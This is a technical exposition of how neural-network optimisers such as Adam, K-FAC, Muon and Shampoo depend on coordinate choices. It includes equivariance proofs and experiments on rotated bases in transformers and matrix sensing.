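The full Fisher matrix has N² entries, which is a trillion for a network with a million parameters. The approximation that needs the least computation keeps only the N diagonal entries. The resulting update, like that of Adam without its square root, is invariant to rescaling each parameter separately but not to maps that mix parameters.

For example, let F have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let the gradient p be (1, 0). The exact update direction is −F⁻¹p = (−0.67, 0.33), but the diagonal approximation gives (−0.5, 0). If we first rotate the coordinates by 45°, F becomes diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and the approximation is exact. The θ₂ component of the approximate update is therefore 0 or 0.33, depending on the coordinates in which we apply the approximation.

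Diagonal approximations also make measurements of trained networks depend on the coordinates. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines the sharpness of a minimum as the trace of F⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian of the loss, and proves that it does not depend on the coordinates. The experiments use only the diagonals of F and H, which the paper acknowledges makes the invariance approximate. With the F above and H equal to the identity, the sharpness is 4/3, but the diagonal estimate is 1 in the original coordinates and 4/3 in the rotated ones.

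Ahmed and colleagues' work was motivated by the rescaling of neighbouring layers, which leaves the diagonal estimate unchanged apart from the effect of the damping they add to F. They also suggest that exact invariance under arbitrary reparameterisations would require structured estimators such as K-FAC, but K-FAC is not invariant under all of them.

### What K-FAC keeps

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, ignores interactions between layers and approximates the Fisher matrix of each layer by two small matrices. Let a layer multiply its input activations a by a weight matrix W to give Wa, and let δ be the derivative of the log-probability with respect to Wa. For one example, the derivative with respect to W is δaᵀ, so the exact Fisher matrix contains averages of products of two entries of a and two entries of δ. K-FAC averages the activations and the derivatives separately:

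K = E[aaᵀ],  D = E[δδᵀ]

If V is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, arranged as a matrix, the update is

ΔW = −η D⁻¹VK⁻¹

For a layer with 1000 inputs and 1000 outputs, K and D each have a million entries, while the layer's exact Fisher matrix has a trillion.

Now suppose that an engineer describes the layer's inputs by Ba and its outputs by CWa, where B and C are invertible matrices, and adjusts the neighbouring computations so that the network stays the same. The weights become W̄ = CWB⁻¹. By the chain rule, δ̄ = (C⁻¹)ᵀδ, and therefore

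K̄ = BKBᵀ,  D̄ = (C⁻¹)ᵀDC⁻¹,  V̄ = (C⁻¹)ᵀVBᵀ

Substituting these into the update, we find that B and C cancel everywhere except at the two ends:

D̄⁻¹V̄K̄⁻¹ = C(D⁻¹VK⁻¹)B⁻¹

This is how an update of W should transform. The map from W to W̄ is linear, so the invariance is exact even for large steps. Appending a constant 1 to the activations makes the biases part of W and extends the result to affine changes.

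The activation functions tanh and sigmoid satisfy tanh(x) = 2 sigmoid(2x) − 1, so replacing one with the other and adjusting the surrounding weights and biases leaves the network's function unchanged. Undamped K-FAC then trains both versions identically, while gradient descent generally does not. Luk and Grosse derive the same invariance from a coordinate-free construction, in which K-FAC is the exact natural gradient for a different metric.

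These changes of coordinates are a small fraction of those possible. For the layer with 1000 inputs and outputs, B and C together have two million entries, while a general linear map on the million weights has a trillion. K-FAC is not invariant under maps that mix weights in other ways, such as rotating one weight into another while leaving the rest unchanged, or under maps that mix the weights of different layers. Damping K and D with multiples of the identity narrows the group further, because the cancellation then works only if B and C are orthogonal.

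## Muon and Shampoo: optimisers that respect rotations of each weight matrix

K-FAC gets its invariance from statistics it gathers inside each layer. Like Adam, Muon and Shampoo use only gradients, but they treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. At the first step they have only one gradient, and no rule that computes a nonzero update from a single gradient can be invariant under every invertible linear map. They are therefore not fully invariant, but they are invariant under rotations of each layer's inputs and outputs.

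### From a norm to an update

A metric converts a gradient into an update by a matrix multiplication. Bernstein and Newhouse allow any function that turns cotangent vectors into tangent vectors, and call it a duality map. They build theirs from a norm, a rule that gives every update a length. When the norm doesn't come from a metric, as with the size of an update's largest entry, the update no longer depends linearly on the gradient.

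Let W be a layer's weight matrix and G the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to its entries (so G is not a metric here). Write ⟨G, T⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries. To first order, an update ΔW changes the loss by ⟨G, ΔW⟩, and steepest descent minimises

⟨G, ΔW⟩ + (λ/2)‖ΔW‖²

where the sharpness λ > 0 sets the penalty on long updates. Write ΔW = −sT, where s is the length and T has norm 1. The expression becomes −s⟨G, T⟩ + λs²/2. Whatever s is, the best T is the one that maximises ⟨G, T⟩, and this T is the output of the duality map. The maximum is the dual norm of G, written ‖G‖†, and the best length is s = ‖G‖†/λ. So

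ΔW = −(‖G‖†/λ) T

In practice, many optimisers keep the direction T and replace the factor in front by a learning rate.

Three norms give three familiar directions. The table shows them for a gradient with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3).

| Norm of the update | Rows of T | ⟨G, T⟩ | Related optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | (0.67, 0.22), (0.22, 0.67) | 4.47 | Gradient descent |
| Largest entry | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 8 | Adam |
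| Spectral | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 6 | Muon, Shampoo |

The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean length of the matrix's entries written as a vector, so T points along G and the full step is −G/λ, which is again gradient descent.

If we limit the largest entry instead, every entry of T can lie between −1 and 1. The sum is largest when each entry equals the sign of the matching derivative, so T = sign(G). As Bernstein and Newhouse note in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024), this is the update Adam makes with its running averages switched off.

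The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. To maximise ⟨G, T⟩ under this norm, take the singular value decomposition

G = UΣVᵀ = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

where the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, the vᵢ are too, and the singular values σᵢ are positive. Then ⟨G, T⟩ = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢᵀTvᵢ. A matrix of spectral norm 1 can't make vᵢ longer, so each uᵢᵀTvᵢ is at most 1 and the total is at most Σᵢ σᵢ. The matrix T = UVᵀ reaches this bound. It has the same singular vectors as G, but every singular value is 1.

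Why measure an update by how far it can stretch a vector? Bernstein and Newhouse answer with a linear model trained on squared error. The layer multiplies its inputs by ΔW, so the spectral norm limits how much an update can change the outputs. If every input vector has length √n for n inputs, and the loss is half the squared error averaged over the examples and the m outputs, then

L(W + ΔW) ≤ L(W) + ⟨G, ΔW⟩ + (n/2m)‖ΔW‖²

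Minimising the right-hand side is steepest descent under the spectral norm. The guarantee on the loss holds only for a linear model, and extending it to whole networks requires more theory.

Bernstein and Newhouse give each layer of a network a norm that suits its role, then combine the norms by taking a weighted maximum. Once one layer takes a full-sized step, the others can too without increasing the combined norm. An earlier method added the norms instead, which leads to updates that change only one layer at a time.

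### Muon, step by step

*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turned the spectral direction into a practical optimiser. A README by Jordan and colleagues lists the Kimi.ai laboratory among the users of Muon for large-scale language-model training. At each step, the basic form of Muon updates each weight matrix as follows:

1. Add the new gradient to a decaying sum of past gradients, M ← βM + G, with β typically 0.95.
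2. Decompose M as UΣVᵀ and replace every positive singular value by 1, which gives UVᵀ.
3. Update the weights, W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

A singular value decomposition is slow on the chips that train networks, so Muon approximates the second step. It divides M by its Frobenius norm and then repeats the following operation five times, in the version that Sengupta, Wang and Brunswic (2026) study in *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature*:

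X ← 3.4445X − 4.775XXᵀX + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

This leaves the singular vectors unchanged and sends each singular value x to 3.4445x − 4.775x³ + 2.0315x⁵. In the example above, M has singular values 4 and 2 on the first step. Five rounds turn them into about 0.69 and 1.11, so the iteration only roughly replaces each singular value by 1. Singular values very close to zero stay well below 1.

With a single parameter, the matrix has one entry and UVᵀ is the sign of that entry. Muon therefore has the same small-step flow as Adam in the running example and fails in the same way. The two differ only when the matrix has more than one entry.

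### Shampoo, step by step

Six years before Muon, Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, proposed keeping one preconditioner for each dimension of a weight array. For a matrix this means one for the rows and one for the columns:

L ← L + GGᵀ,  R ← R + GᵀG

W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

Both sums start from a small multiple of the identity, εI. To see the connection with Muon, drop the sums and use only the current gradient. Then GGᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, so its power −1/4 is UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, and similarly on the right. Each side removes the square root of every singular value, which leaves

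UΣ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ

So Shampoo without its memory is spectral descent.

In *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature*, Artemev, Xia and colleagues (2026) derive the same updates without choosing a norm. If a symmetry permutes the hidden neurons, one computed gradient also gives the gradient at every permuted copy of the weights. Comparing gradients at different points can estimate curvature, so they average over all the copies. A suitable group of permutations with sign flips yields the curvature estimate behind Shampoo and Muon. Larger groups need less computation, but their copies lie further from the current weights and give less information about the curvature there.

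The version of Shampoo in Frans, Levine and Abbeel's *A Stable Whitening Optimizer for Efficient Neural Network Training* (2025) uses moving averages, a power of −1/2 and inverses that are recomputed only occasionally. In their language-model tests, it diverged in over half of the trials, and in all of those that kept the same inverses for more than 25 steps. Their replacement, SPlus, rewrites the gradient in the eigenvectors of L and R, takes the sign of every entry and converts the result back. This is sign descent in axes that rotate with the gradients, so its steps respect rotations, unlike Adam's (as long as no eigenvalues coincide).

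### Proof that both respect rotations

The weights and derivatives transform as in the proof for K-FAC. If a layer's inputs become Ba and its outputs CWa, then

W̄ = CWB⁻¹,  Ḡ = (C⁻¹)ᵀGBᵀ

Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, start from the same law. If B and C are orthogonal, the law simplifies to W̄ = CWBᵀ and Ḡ = CGBᵀ. The gradient then transforms exactly as the weights do, so an optimiser respects these rotations if its update transforms in the same way whenever the gradient does.

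For Muon, the sum of past gradients becomes M̄ = CMBᵀ, because both runs start it at zero and each new gradient transforms this way. Its singular value decomposition is

M̄ = (CU) Σ (BV)ᵀ

and the update is (CU)(BV)ᵀ = C(UVᵀ)Bᵀ, as required. The five-round approximation passes too. Rotations don't change the Frobenius norm, and M̄M̄ᵀM̄ = C(MMᵀM)Bᵀ, so each round turns with the coordinates however poorly it approximates UVᵀ.

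For Shampoo, GGᵀ becomes C(GGᵀ)Cᵀ and GᵀG becomes B(GᵀG)Bᵀ. The starting matrix εI is unchanged by a rotation, so L̄ = CLCᵀ and R̄ = BRBᵀ. Taking a power changes only the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, so

L̄^(−1/4) Ḡ R̄^(−1/4) = C L^(−1/4) CᵀCGBᵀB R^(−1/4) Bᵀ = C (L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)) Bᵀ

As for K-FAC, both results are exact at any step size.

Rotating inputs and outputs by 45° turns the gradient with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) into a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 2. The spectral direction is the identity matrix both before and after, which is consistent because the same rotation leaves the identity unchanged. The sign rule gives a matrix of four ones before the rotation and the identity after it. Rotating the matrix of ones gives a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0, not the identity, so the sign rule, unlike the spectral direction, does not respect the rotation.

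### Which rules respect rotations from the right?

In a product of two matrices, such as the query and key weights of an attention head, we can rotate the dimension that they share without changing the product. If we write each matrix with that dimension as its columns, its gradient G becomes GQ for an orthogonal Q. Singh characterises every update rule Φ that uses only the current gradient and respects all such rotations. The condition Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q holds for every Q exactly when

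Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

for some matrix-valued function H. One direction is immediate, since (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ. The other adapts a 2021 result of Villar and colleagues:

1. Take the reflection that fixes every row of G and flips all directions perpendicular to the rows. It leaves G unchanged, so it must leave Φ(G) unchanged. The rows of Φ(G) are therefore combinations of the rows of G, and Φ(G) = XG with X = Φ(G)G⁺, where G⁺ is the Moore-Penrose inverse.
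2. Rotating G does not change X, because (GQ)⁺ = QᵀG⁺ and the two rotations cancel.
3. If two gradients have the same GGᵀ, they have the same singular values and left singular vectors, so one is a rotation of the other. By the previous step they share the same X, which means that X depends only on GGᵀ.

For gradient descent, H is a multiple of the identity. For the spectral direction, it is (GGᵀ)^(−1/2), restricted to the nonzero singular values. Adafactor, a relative of Adam that needs less memory, scales each entry using the sums of squared derivatives in its row and its column. The rotation preserves the row sums, which are the diagonal of GGᵀ, but not the column sums, so Adafactor doesn't meet the theorem's condition. A version of Adam that shares one scale across each row does meet it.

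The theorem allows H to be any function, even a constant one, which multiplies G on the left by a fixed matrix. That rule respects every rotation from the right but generally none from the left. If H applies one scalar function to the eigenvalues of GGᵀ, the rule respects rotations from both sides and only changes each singular value σ of G to some h(σ). Gradient descent has h(σ) = ησ and spectral descent has h(σ) = η. Since both are equivariant on both sides, equivariance can't be used to decide which is better.

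Singh gives a quick test for steepest descent under a norm. If ‖TQ‖ = ‖T‖ for every T and every orthogonal Q, and the rule breaks ties consistently, then it respects rotations from the right. Because ⟨GQ, TQ⟩ = ⟨G, T⟩, rotating the best update T for a gradient G gives the best update for GQ. The Frobenius and spectral norms pass because they depend only on singular values. The largest-absolute-entry norm fails because a 45° rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which changes the norm from 1 to 0.71. The test is sufficient but not necessary, since some equivariant rules don't come from any norm.

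The same argument applies to any linear change of coordinates that preserves the norm. The approach can't cover every linear change, because doubling a nonzero update doubles its length under any norm. Transforming the norm along with the coordinates would face the same objection as transforming a metric with them.

### General changes of a layer's inputs

Sengupta and colleagues give a counterexample for Muon. A layer has two inputs and one output, and its gradient is (1, 1). If we double the first input and halve its weight, B is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and the new gradient is GBᵀ = (2, 1). With a single row, UVᵀ is the gradient divided by its length, or (0.89, 0.45). Converting back multiplies by B and gives (1.79, 0.45), whereas Muon in the original coordinates gives (0.71, 0.71). The two updates point in different directions, so changing the learning rate cannot make them match.

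The remedy uses K = E[aaᵀ], the matrix of average products of inputs that K-FAC also uses. Choose a matrix P with PPᵀ = K⁻¹. Input-whitened Muon steps along

S = polar(GP)Pᵀ

where polar(X) is X with every positive singular value replaced by 1. This is steepest descent under the spectral norm of ΔW K^(1/2), which measures an update by its effect on the inputs that the layer actually receives.

Now replace a by Ba and leave the outputs alone. The transformation law reduces to

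W̄ = WB⁻¹,  Ḡ = GBᵀ,  K̄ = BKBᵀ

so P̄ = (B⁻¹)ᵀP satisfies P̄P̄ᵀ = K̄⁻¹. The two changes cancel inside the polar factor:

ḠP̄ = GBᵀ(B⁻¹)ᵀP = GP

The new direction is therefore S̄ = polar(GP)PᵀB⁻¹ = SB⁻¹, which is how an update of W should transform. Any other square root of K̄⁻¹ has the form P̄Q for some orthogonal Q. It gives the same direction, because Muon respects rotations from the right and so polar(GPQ)(P̄Q)ᵀ = polar(GP)QQᵀP̄ᵀ = S̄.

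If the original inputs in the counterexample have K = I, then K̄ has diagonal entries 4 and 1, and P̄ has diagonal entries ½ and 1. Whitening turns the new gradient (2, 1) back into (1, 1), and the resulting step is (0.71, 0.71) in the original coordinates.

Sengupta and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a computer proof checker, for every invertible B. The theorem covers the exact polar factor, the five-round approximation, and weight decay that multiplies W by a constant. It doesn't contradict the impossibility result for single gradients, because K comes from the layer's inputs.

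They also proved that on least squares, whitening removes the effect of badly scaled inputs. Let W* be the best weights, factor K as RRᵀ with R invertible, and measure the error by E = (W − W*)R. The gradient is (W − W*)K, so with P = (Rᵀ)⁻¹, GP = E and the update gives

E ← E − η polar(E)

K no longer appears, so every such problem trains like one with K = I. In the language-model runs, however, the exact theory did not lead to lower loss.

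Those runs used a damped version, which divides K by its average eigenvalue and adds 0.1 times the identity. It is only approximately equivariant. In the counterexample, the two parts of the converted step should be equal. Plain Muon makes the first part four times as large as the second, and the damped version makes it 1.18 times as large.

Even with whitened inputs, the method is invariant only to rotations of the output coordinates. Using K-FAC's other matrix, D = E[δδᵀ], could remove this restriction by the same algebra.

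Muon's update also depends on which weights are stored together as one matrix, even though this choice changes neither the network's function nor its coordinates. If two 1×2 blocks both have gradient (1, 0), Muon moves each by (1, 0) when they are stored separately, but by only (0.71, 0) when they are stacked into a single 2×2 matrix. Sengupta and colleagues point out that this arises in transformers, where some code stores the query, key and value weights together and some stores them separately.

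### How the groups compare

The table lists the linear changes of one weight matrix that each method respects, and gives their number of free parameters for a layer with 1000 inputs and 1000 outputs.

| Algorithm | Changes respected | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Reordering entries and flipping their signs | None |
| Muon, Shampoo | CWBᵀ, with C and B orthogonal | 999,000 |
| Input-whitened Muon | CWB⁻¹, with C orthogonal and B invertible | About 1.5 million |
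| K-FAC without damping | CWB⁻¹, with C and B invertible | About 2 million |
| Gradient descent, Nesterov | Any orthogonal map of the list of entries | About 500 billion |
| Newton, natural gradient, Gauss-Newton | Any invertible map of the list of entries | A trillion |

The rows are in order of size, but they aren't all nested. Adam respects swapping two individual weights and Muon doesn't. For a gradient with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), Muon's direction is the identity. If Muon respected swaps, swapping the two weights in the bottom row would give rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), but it gives (0.89, 0) and (0.45, 0). Similarly, whitened Muon respects rescaling one input but not rotations that mix arbitrary weights, while the reverse is true of gradient descent.

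Gradient descent respects every change of coordinates that Muon respects, so coordinate independence is no reason to prefer Muon to gradient descent. It can be a reason to prefer Muon to Adam, if invariance to rotations of a layer's inputs and outputs matters more than invariance to shuffling individual weights. These rotations include symmetries of transformers, such as rotations of queries and keys.

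Lau and Su accordingly match each layer's optimiser to that layer's own symmetries, rather than aiming for equivariance under all invertible maps. An embedding matrix has one row per token. It makes sense to renumber the tokens but not to mix them by a rotation, so Lau and Su want an update that respects permutations of the rows and rotations of the columns. One such update divides each row of the gradient by its length. For the output layer, adding the same number to every token's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so Lau and Su remove that direction from the update.

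*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes this as a way to decide which optimiser handles which parameters, and notes that Muon commonly leaves the parameters outside the hidden layers to AdamW. Rotating the vectors that pass between a transformer's layers also rotates its embedding matrix, and AdamW is not invariant to that rotation. A network trained this way can therefore depend on the choice of axes, even though Muon's updates to its own matrices do not.

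## Experiments that rotate the coordinates

Rotating the coordinates provably changes Adam's path, but the proofs don't show how much this affects training or whether it helps or hurts. Several groups have tested this by running Adam in rotated coordinates while keeping the network and data fixed. In transformers, a random rotation slows Adam down, but some carefully chosen rotations work better than the usual coordinates.

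These tests don't require rewriting the network. Let θ̄ = Rθ for a rotation R. The gradient in the new coordinates is Rp, so Adam computes its averages m̄ and v̄ from Rp instead of p. Converting the resulting step back to the old coordinates gives

Δθ = −η Rᵀ(m̄/(√v̄ + ε))

with the square root and the division acting on each entry, as usual. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) includes a derivation of this equivalence. An experimenter can therefore compute gradients with ordinary software, rotate them, pass them to Adam and rotate the update back. AdamW's weight decay needs no adjustment, because shrinking θ̄ by 1% also shrinks θ by 1%.

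The size of R is a bigger problem. For GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, R would have 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, build a rotation from smaller matrices. They shuffle all the parameters, arrange them in a three-dimensional block, apply a small orthogonal matrix along each dimension and flatten the block, then do all of this a second time. For example, 125 million numbers fill a cube with sides of 500, so each pass needs only three 500 × 500 matrices. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, combine permutations with rotations of 768 parameters at a time.

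### Random rotations slow Adam in transformers

Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on web text and a vision transformer with 22 million parameters on ImageNet. They used AdamW with the same settings for every rotation and varied which weights a rotation could mix.

| Scope | Weights that the rotation mixes | Effect on the transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise | Those leading into the same output neuron | No harm, and a slight gain for GPT-2 |
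| Input-wise | Those coming from the same input neuron | Some slowdown |
| Layer-wise | All those in a layer | A larger slowdown |
| Global | All those in the network | 16% slower for GPT-2, 96% slower for the vision transformer |

They also trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet, and the rotations had little effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be why Adam has historically had less of an advantage over stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on such networks.

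As a check, GPT-2 was also trained with SGD, which performed the same with a global rotation as without one, as the theory requires. Rounding errors therefore don't explain Adam's slowdown under rotation. The check required switching off FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention that amplifies rounding errors.

Rotating one type of layer at a time did little harm for most types. The main exceptions were the value matrices in the attention layers and, above all, the embedding matrix. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because some tokens are much more frequent than others. Adam's separate scales allow large steps for rare tokens, whose gradients are small on average. A rotation that mixes rare tokens with common ones interferes with this. Rotating only within each token's row did no noticeable harm.

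Xie and colleagues ran a similar experiment on GPT-2 and added a comparison with AdaSGD, a version of Adam that divides every parameter's update by the same number, computed from the average squared derivative. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change that average, so it doesn't affect how AdaSGD trains. Over 100,000 steps, ordinary Adam lowered the loss fastest, followed by AdaSGD and then Adam in randomly rotated coordinates.

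All three methods used a peak learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴. Halving it made all three worse, while tripling it improved ordinary Adam, made rotated Adam worse and caused AdaSGD to fail completely. Tuning the rate for each method within this range would therefore have widened ordinary Adam's lead, so the shared rate did not favour it.

These experiments rule out explanations of Adam's success that rely only on rotation-invariant properties of the loss, such as its largest curvature. Such a theory gives the same guarantee in every rotated basis, so it can't explain why Adam does better in one of them.

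Adam seems to benefit from its dependence on the basis in these experiments, because the usual coordinates contain useful information about the network. A rotation-equivariant algorithm can't use that information. AdaSGD, which is rotation-equivariant but otherwise very similar to Adam, trained more slowly.

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. No one seems to have published a repeat of the random-rotation test on a much larger language model, so the size of the effect at that scale is unknown.

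### Why the usual coordinates might suit Adam

The running example has only one parameter and can't be rotated, but a loss with two parameters is enough to see what can go wrong:

L = (θ₁² + 0.01θ₂²)/2

At the point (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 0.01). Adam's first step is −η(1, 1), which points straight at the minimum even though the loss is much flatter along θ₂. If we rotate the coordinates by 45°, the gradient becomes (0.714, −0.700) and Adam's step becomes η(−1, 1). In the original coordinates, this step is −η(1.41, 0), which leaves θ₂ unchanged.

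The rotation mixes a steep direction with a flat one, so both new coordinates have derivatives of about the same size, and Adam scales them about equally instead of boosting the flat direction. Zhang and colleagues observed something similar in GPT-2. After training under a global random rotation, Adam's averages of squared derivatives were more alike across parameters than after training without rotation, so the effective learning rates varied less.

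Xie and colleagues propose a way to measure how well a basis suits Adam: add up the absolute values of all the entries of the Hessian H. The reason is easiest to see for sign descent, which is Adam without its averages. Each step moves every parameter by η, up or down. If s is the vector of signs, the second-order change in the loss is

½η² sᵀHs ≤ ½η² Σᵢⱼ |Hᵢⱼ|

Let C be an upper bound on this sum everywhere. A step then lowers the loss by at least η‖p‖₁ − ½Cη², where ‖p‖₁ is the sum of the absolute derivatives. The loss can't fall by more than its initial excess D over the minimum. Adding up T steps, we find that at some step

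‖p‖₁ ≤ D/(Tη) + Cη/2

With the best choice of η, the right-hand side is √(2CD/T), so a smaller C guarantees faster progress. Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for Adam with noisy gradients and no running average m.

For AdaSGD, the theory replaces C with the largest curvature times the number of parameters, which doesn't change under rotation. In the example above, this product is 2, while the sum of absolute Hessian entries is 1.01 in the usual coordinates and 2 after the rotation. The rotation therefore removes the advantage that the theory gives Adam.

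The measure was tested by minimising a quadratic loss with 1000 parameters. The Hessian started diagonal, and increasingly strong rotations mixed its entries. Each run took 100 steps with a tuned learning rate.

| Coordinates | Sum of absolute Hessian entries, per parameter | Adam's final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| Slightly rotated | 0.083 | 0.00066 |
| More rotated | 0.507 | 0.00134 |
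| Strongly rotated | 1.237 | 0.00183 |
| Almost randomly rotated | 2.599 | 0.00254 |

The measure ranks Adam's runs correctly but less reliably predicts when AdaSGD will beat Adam. AdaSGD's corresponding number per parameter is 1, so the theory predicts that it will do better than Adam in the last two rows, but its final loss was 0.00405, worse than Adam's in every row.

The measure is also hard to compare between networks. At the end of training GPT-2, Xie and colleagues estimated it at 2.4 for ordinary Adam and 14.4 for rotated Adam, a factor of six. For ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were 0.0036 and 0.99, a factor of over 270. Yet the rotation raised ResNet-18's training loss only from 0.036 to 0.049, at the best learning rate for each. This effect is still clearer than the one Zhang and colleagues found for ResNet-50. The two experiments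 differed in the network, the images and the length of training, so they don't show how much convolutional networks in general depend on the basis.

Zhang and colleagues checked the same measure on GPT-2. It got worse under global rotations and better under a helpful rotation described below, as it should, but it didn't match the slight gain from output-wise rotations. Two other explanations did worse:

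- Some convergence proofs assume a limit on the largest entry of the gradient. Global rotations made this entry smaller, which would predict faster training, but Adam became slower.
- Another idea is that only weights leading into the same output neuron interact much, so that the Hessian consists of separate blocks. This would explain why output-wise rotations are harmless. The entries within a block were indeed much larger than the others. But the others are so numerous that they contributed more to changes in the gradient.

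### Rotations that help Adam

Zhang and colleagues also tried rotating the coordinates to follow the gradient. For each weight matrix with gradient G, they computed the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ and used U and V to rotate the two sides of the matrix, repeating the calculation every 250 steps. Adam trained GPT-2 faster with this rotation than in the usual coordinates, so the usual coordinates are not the best ones for Adam.

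The connection with Muon helps to explain this. In the new coordinates, the gradient is UᵀGV = Σ, a diagonal matrix. Without its moving averages, Adam replaces each positive entry with 1 and leaves the zeros unchanged. Rotating the result back gives UVᵀ, which is exactly Muon's direction when Muon also uses only the current gradient. With moving averages and a decomposition that is up to 250 steps old, the match is approximate.

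This suggested also judging a basis by how nearly equal the singular values of Adam's update are. Zhang and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the singular values by their mean, so 0 means they are all equal. The helpful rotation gave the lowest values, the global random rotation gave the highest, and output-wise rotations gave values close to those with no rotation. This ranking matches training performance better than the rankings from the other measures do. But the evidence is a correlation across a handful of rotations of one model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why more equal singular values should lead to faster training.

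It is also unclear which rotation would be best. *ARO* (2026) treats the choice of rotation as part of designing an optimiser for large language models. One candidate is the rotation that makes the loss fall fastest at the current step. For sign descent, the rate of decrease is the sum of the absolute values of the rotated gradient's entries. In the example with two parameters, this sum is 1.01 in the usual coordinates and 1.41 after the rotation, although the rotated step makes no progress along θ₂. *ARO* warns that pushing this rate too high can also make training unstable when the gradients are noisy.

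### Rotating the data

Rotating a neuron's inputs has the same effect as rotating its weights in the opposite direction. So a method that depends on the basis of the weights can also depend on the coordinates used to record the data.

DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, study classification problems whose best decision boundary is curved. They find that rotating the data can strongly affect how well a network trained with Adam generalises, and that reparameterising the network can reduce this sensitivity.

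A rotation can help or hurt depending on which features it spreads out. *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (2026) compares AdamW with SGD plus a penalty on squared weights, using inputs that combine a digit with a shortcut feature. When random rotations of the shortcut's coordinates spread it over many input coordinates, AdamW did 18.4 to 19.0 percentage points worse than SGD. Rotating the digit's coordinates instead had the opposite effect. When the rotation mixed all the input coordinates, AdamW did 5.8 to 8.4 points better than SGD.

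The paper's explanation compares a limit on each weight, which resembles AdamW's bias, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Suppose that no weight can exceed 1. A feature of length 1 that lies in a single input can then contribute at most 1 to the output, but if it is spread evenly over 100 inputs, it can contribute 100 × 0.1 = 10. With a limit on the Euclidean length, the maximum contribution is the same in both cases. This accounts well for the results when only the shortcut rotates, but it doesn't explain AdamW's lead when all the inputs rotate. In that case the two kinds of limit gave nearly equal results, though the test used only five rotations.

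### Nine optimisers on matrix sensing

In the transformer experiments, the basis affected how quickly training lowered the loss. Singh studies a problem where many solutions fit the data perfectly, and the optimiser determines which one training reaches.

The task, called matrix sensing, is to recover a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random weighted sums of its entries. The matrix has 1600 entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, most of them with a much higher rank. The model is a product UVᵀ of two 40 × 40 matrices that start close to zero. For any orthogonal Q, replacing U by UQ and V by VQ leaves the product unchanged, so the loss doesn't depend on the choice of basis.

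Singh ran nine optimisers with three random seeds each until they fitted the data. The error is the distance from the hidden matrix, divided by that matrix's size.

| Optimiser | Respects the rotations | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 |
| Adam with one shared scale | Yes | 0.201 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 |
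| RMSProp | No | 0.527 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 |

Lion and signum both take the sign of an average of past gradients. Adam with one shared scale is essentially AdaSGD. The highest error in any run of a method that respects rotations was 0.313, which is below the lowest error in any run of the other methods, 0.337.

Singh chose each learning rate by the error it gave on the hidden matrix, which nobody would know in practice. Choosing the rate that fits the measurements fastest instead gives Muon an error of 0.91, which puts it in the wrong group. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates, so this choice hardly affects it.

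A control experiment tested Adam's symmetry by transforming its starting point. A signed permutation, which should be a symmetry of Adam, changed the path by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. A dense rotation changed the path by 0.91 and the final matrix by 0.33.

The rotation made no clear difference to the average error, which changed by −0.008 ± 0.017. We should expect this, because the starting weights come from a normal distribution that is the same in every rotated basis, so no basis can be better on average. Adam does about equally badly in every basis here, so an unlucky choice of basis doesn't explain its poor performance. In transformers, however, Adam does better in the usual basis than in a random one.

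### How much of the gap comes from broken symmetry?

Besides having a different symmetry, Adam differs from gradient descent in how it grows the singular values of UVᵀ. Starting from small weights, gradient descent grows the large singular values first, which favours low-rank solutions. Adam enlarges the steps of coordinates with small gradients, so the small singular values grow sooner than under gradient descent.

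To separate the effects, Singh first blended Adam's individual scales with a single shared scale. At a fixed learning rate, the error fell steadily from 0.576 to 0.201 as the blend moved from individual scales to the shared one. This shows that the individual scales cause the problem, but it doesn't show whether they do so by breaking the symmetry.

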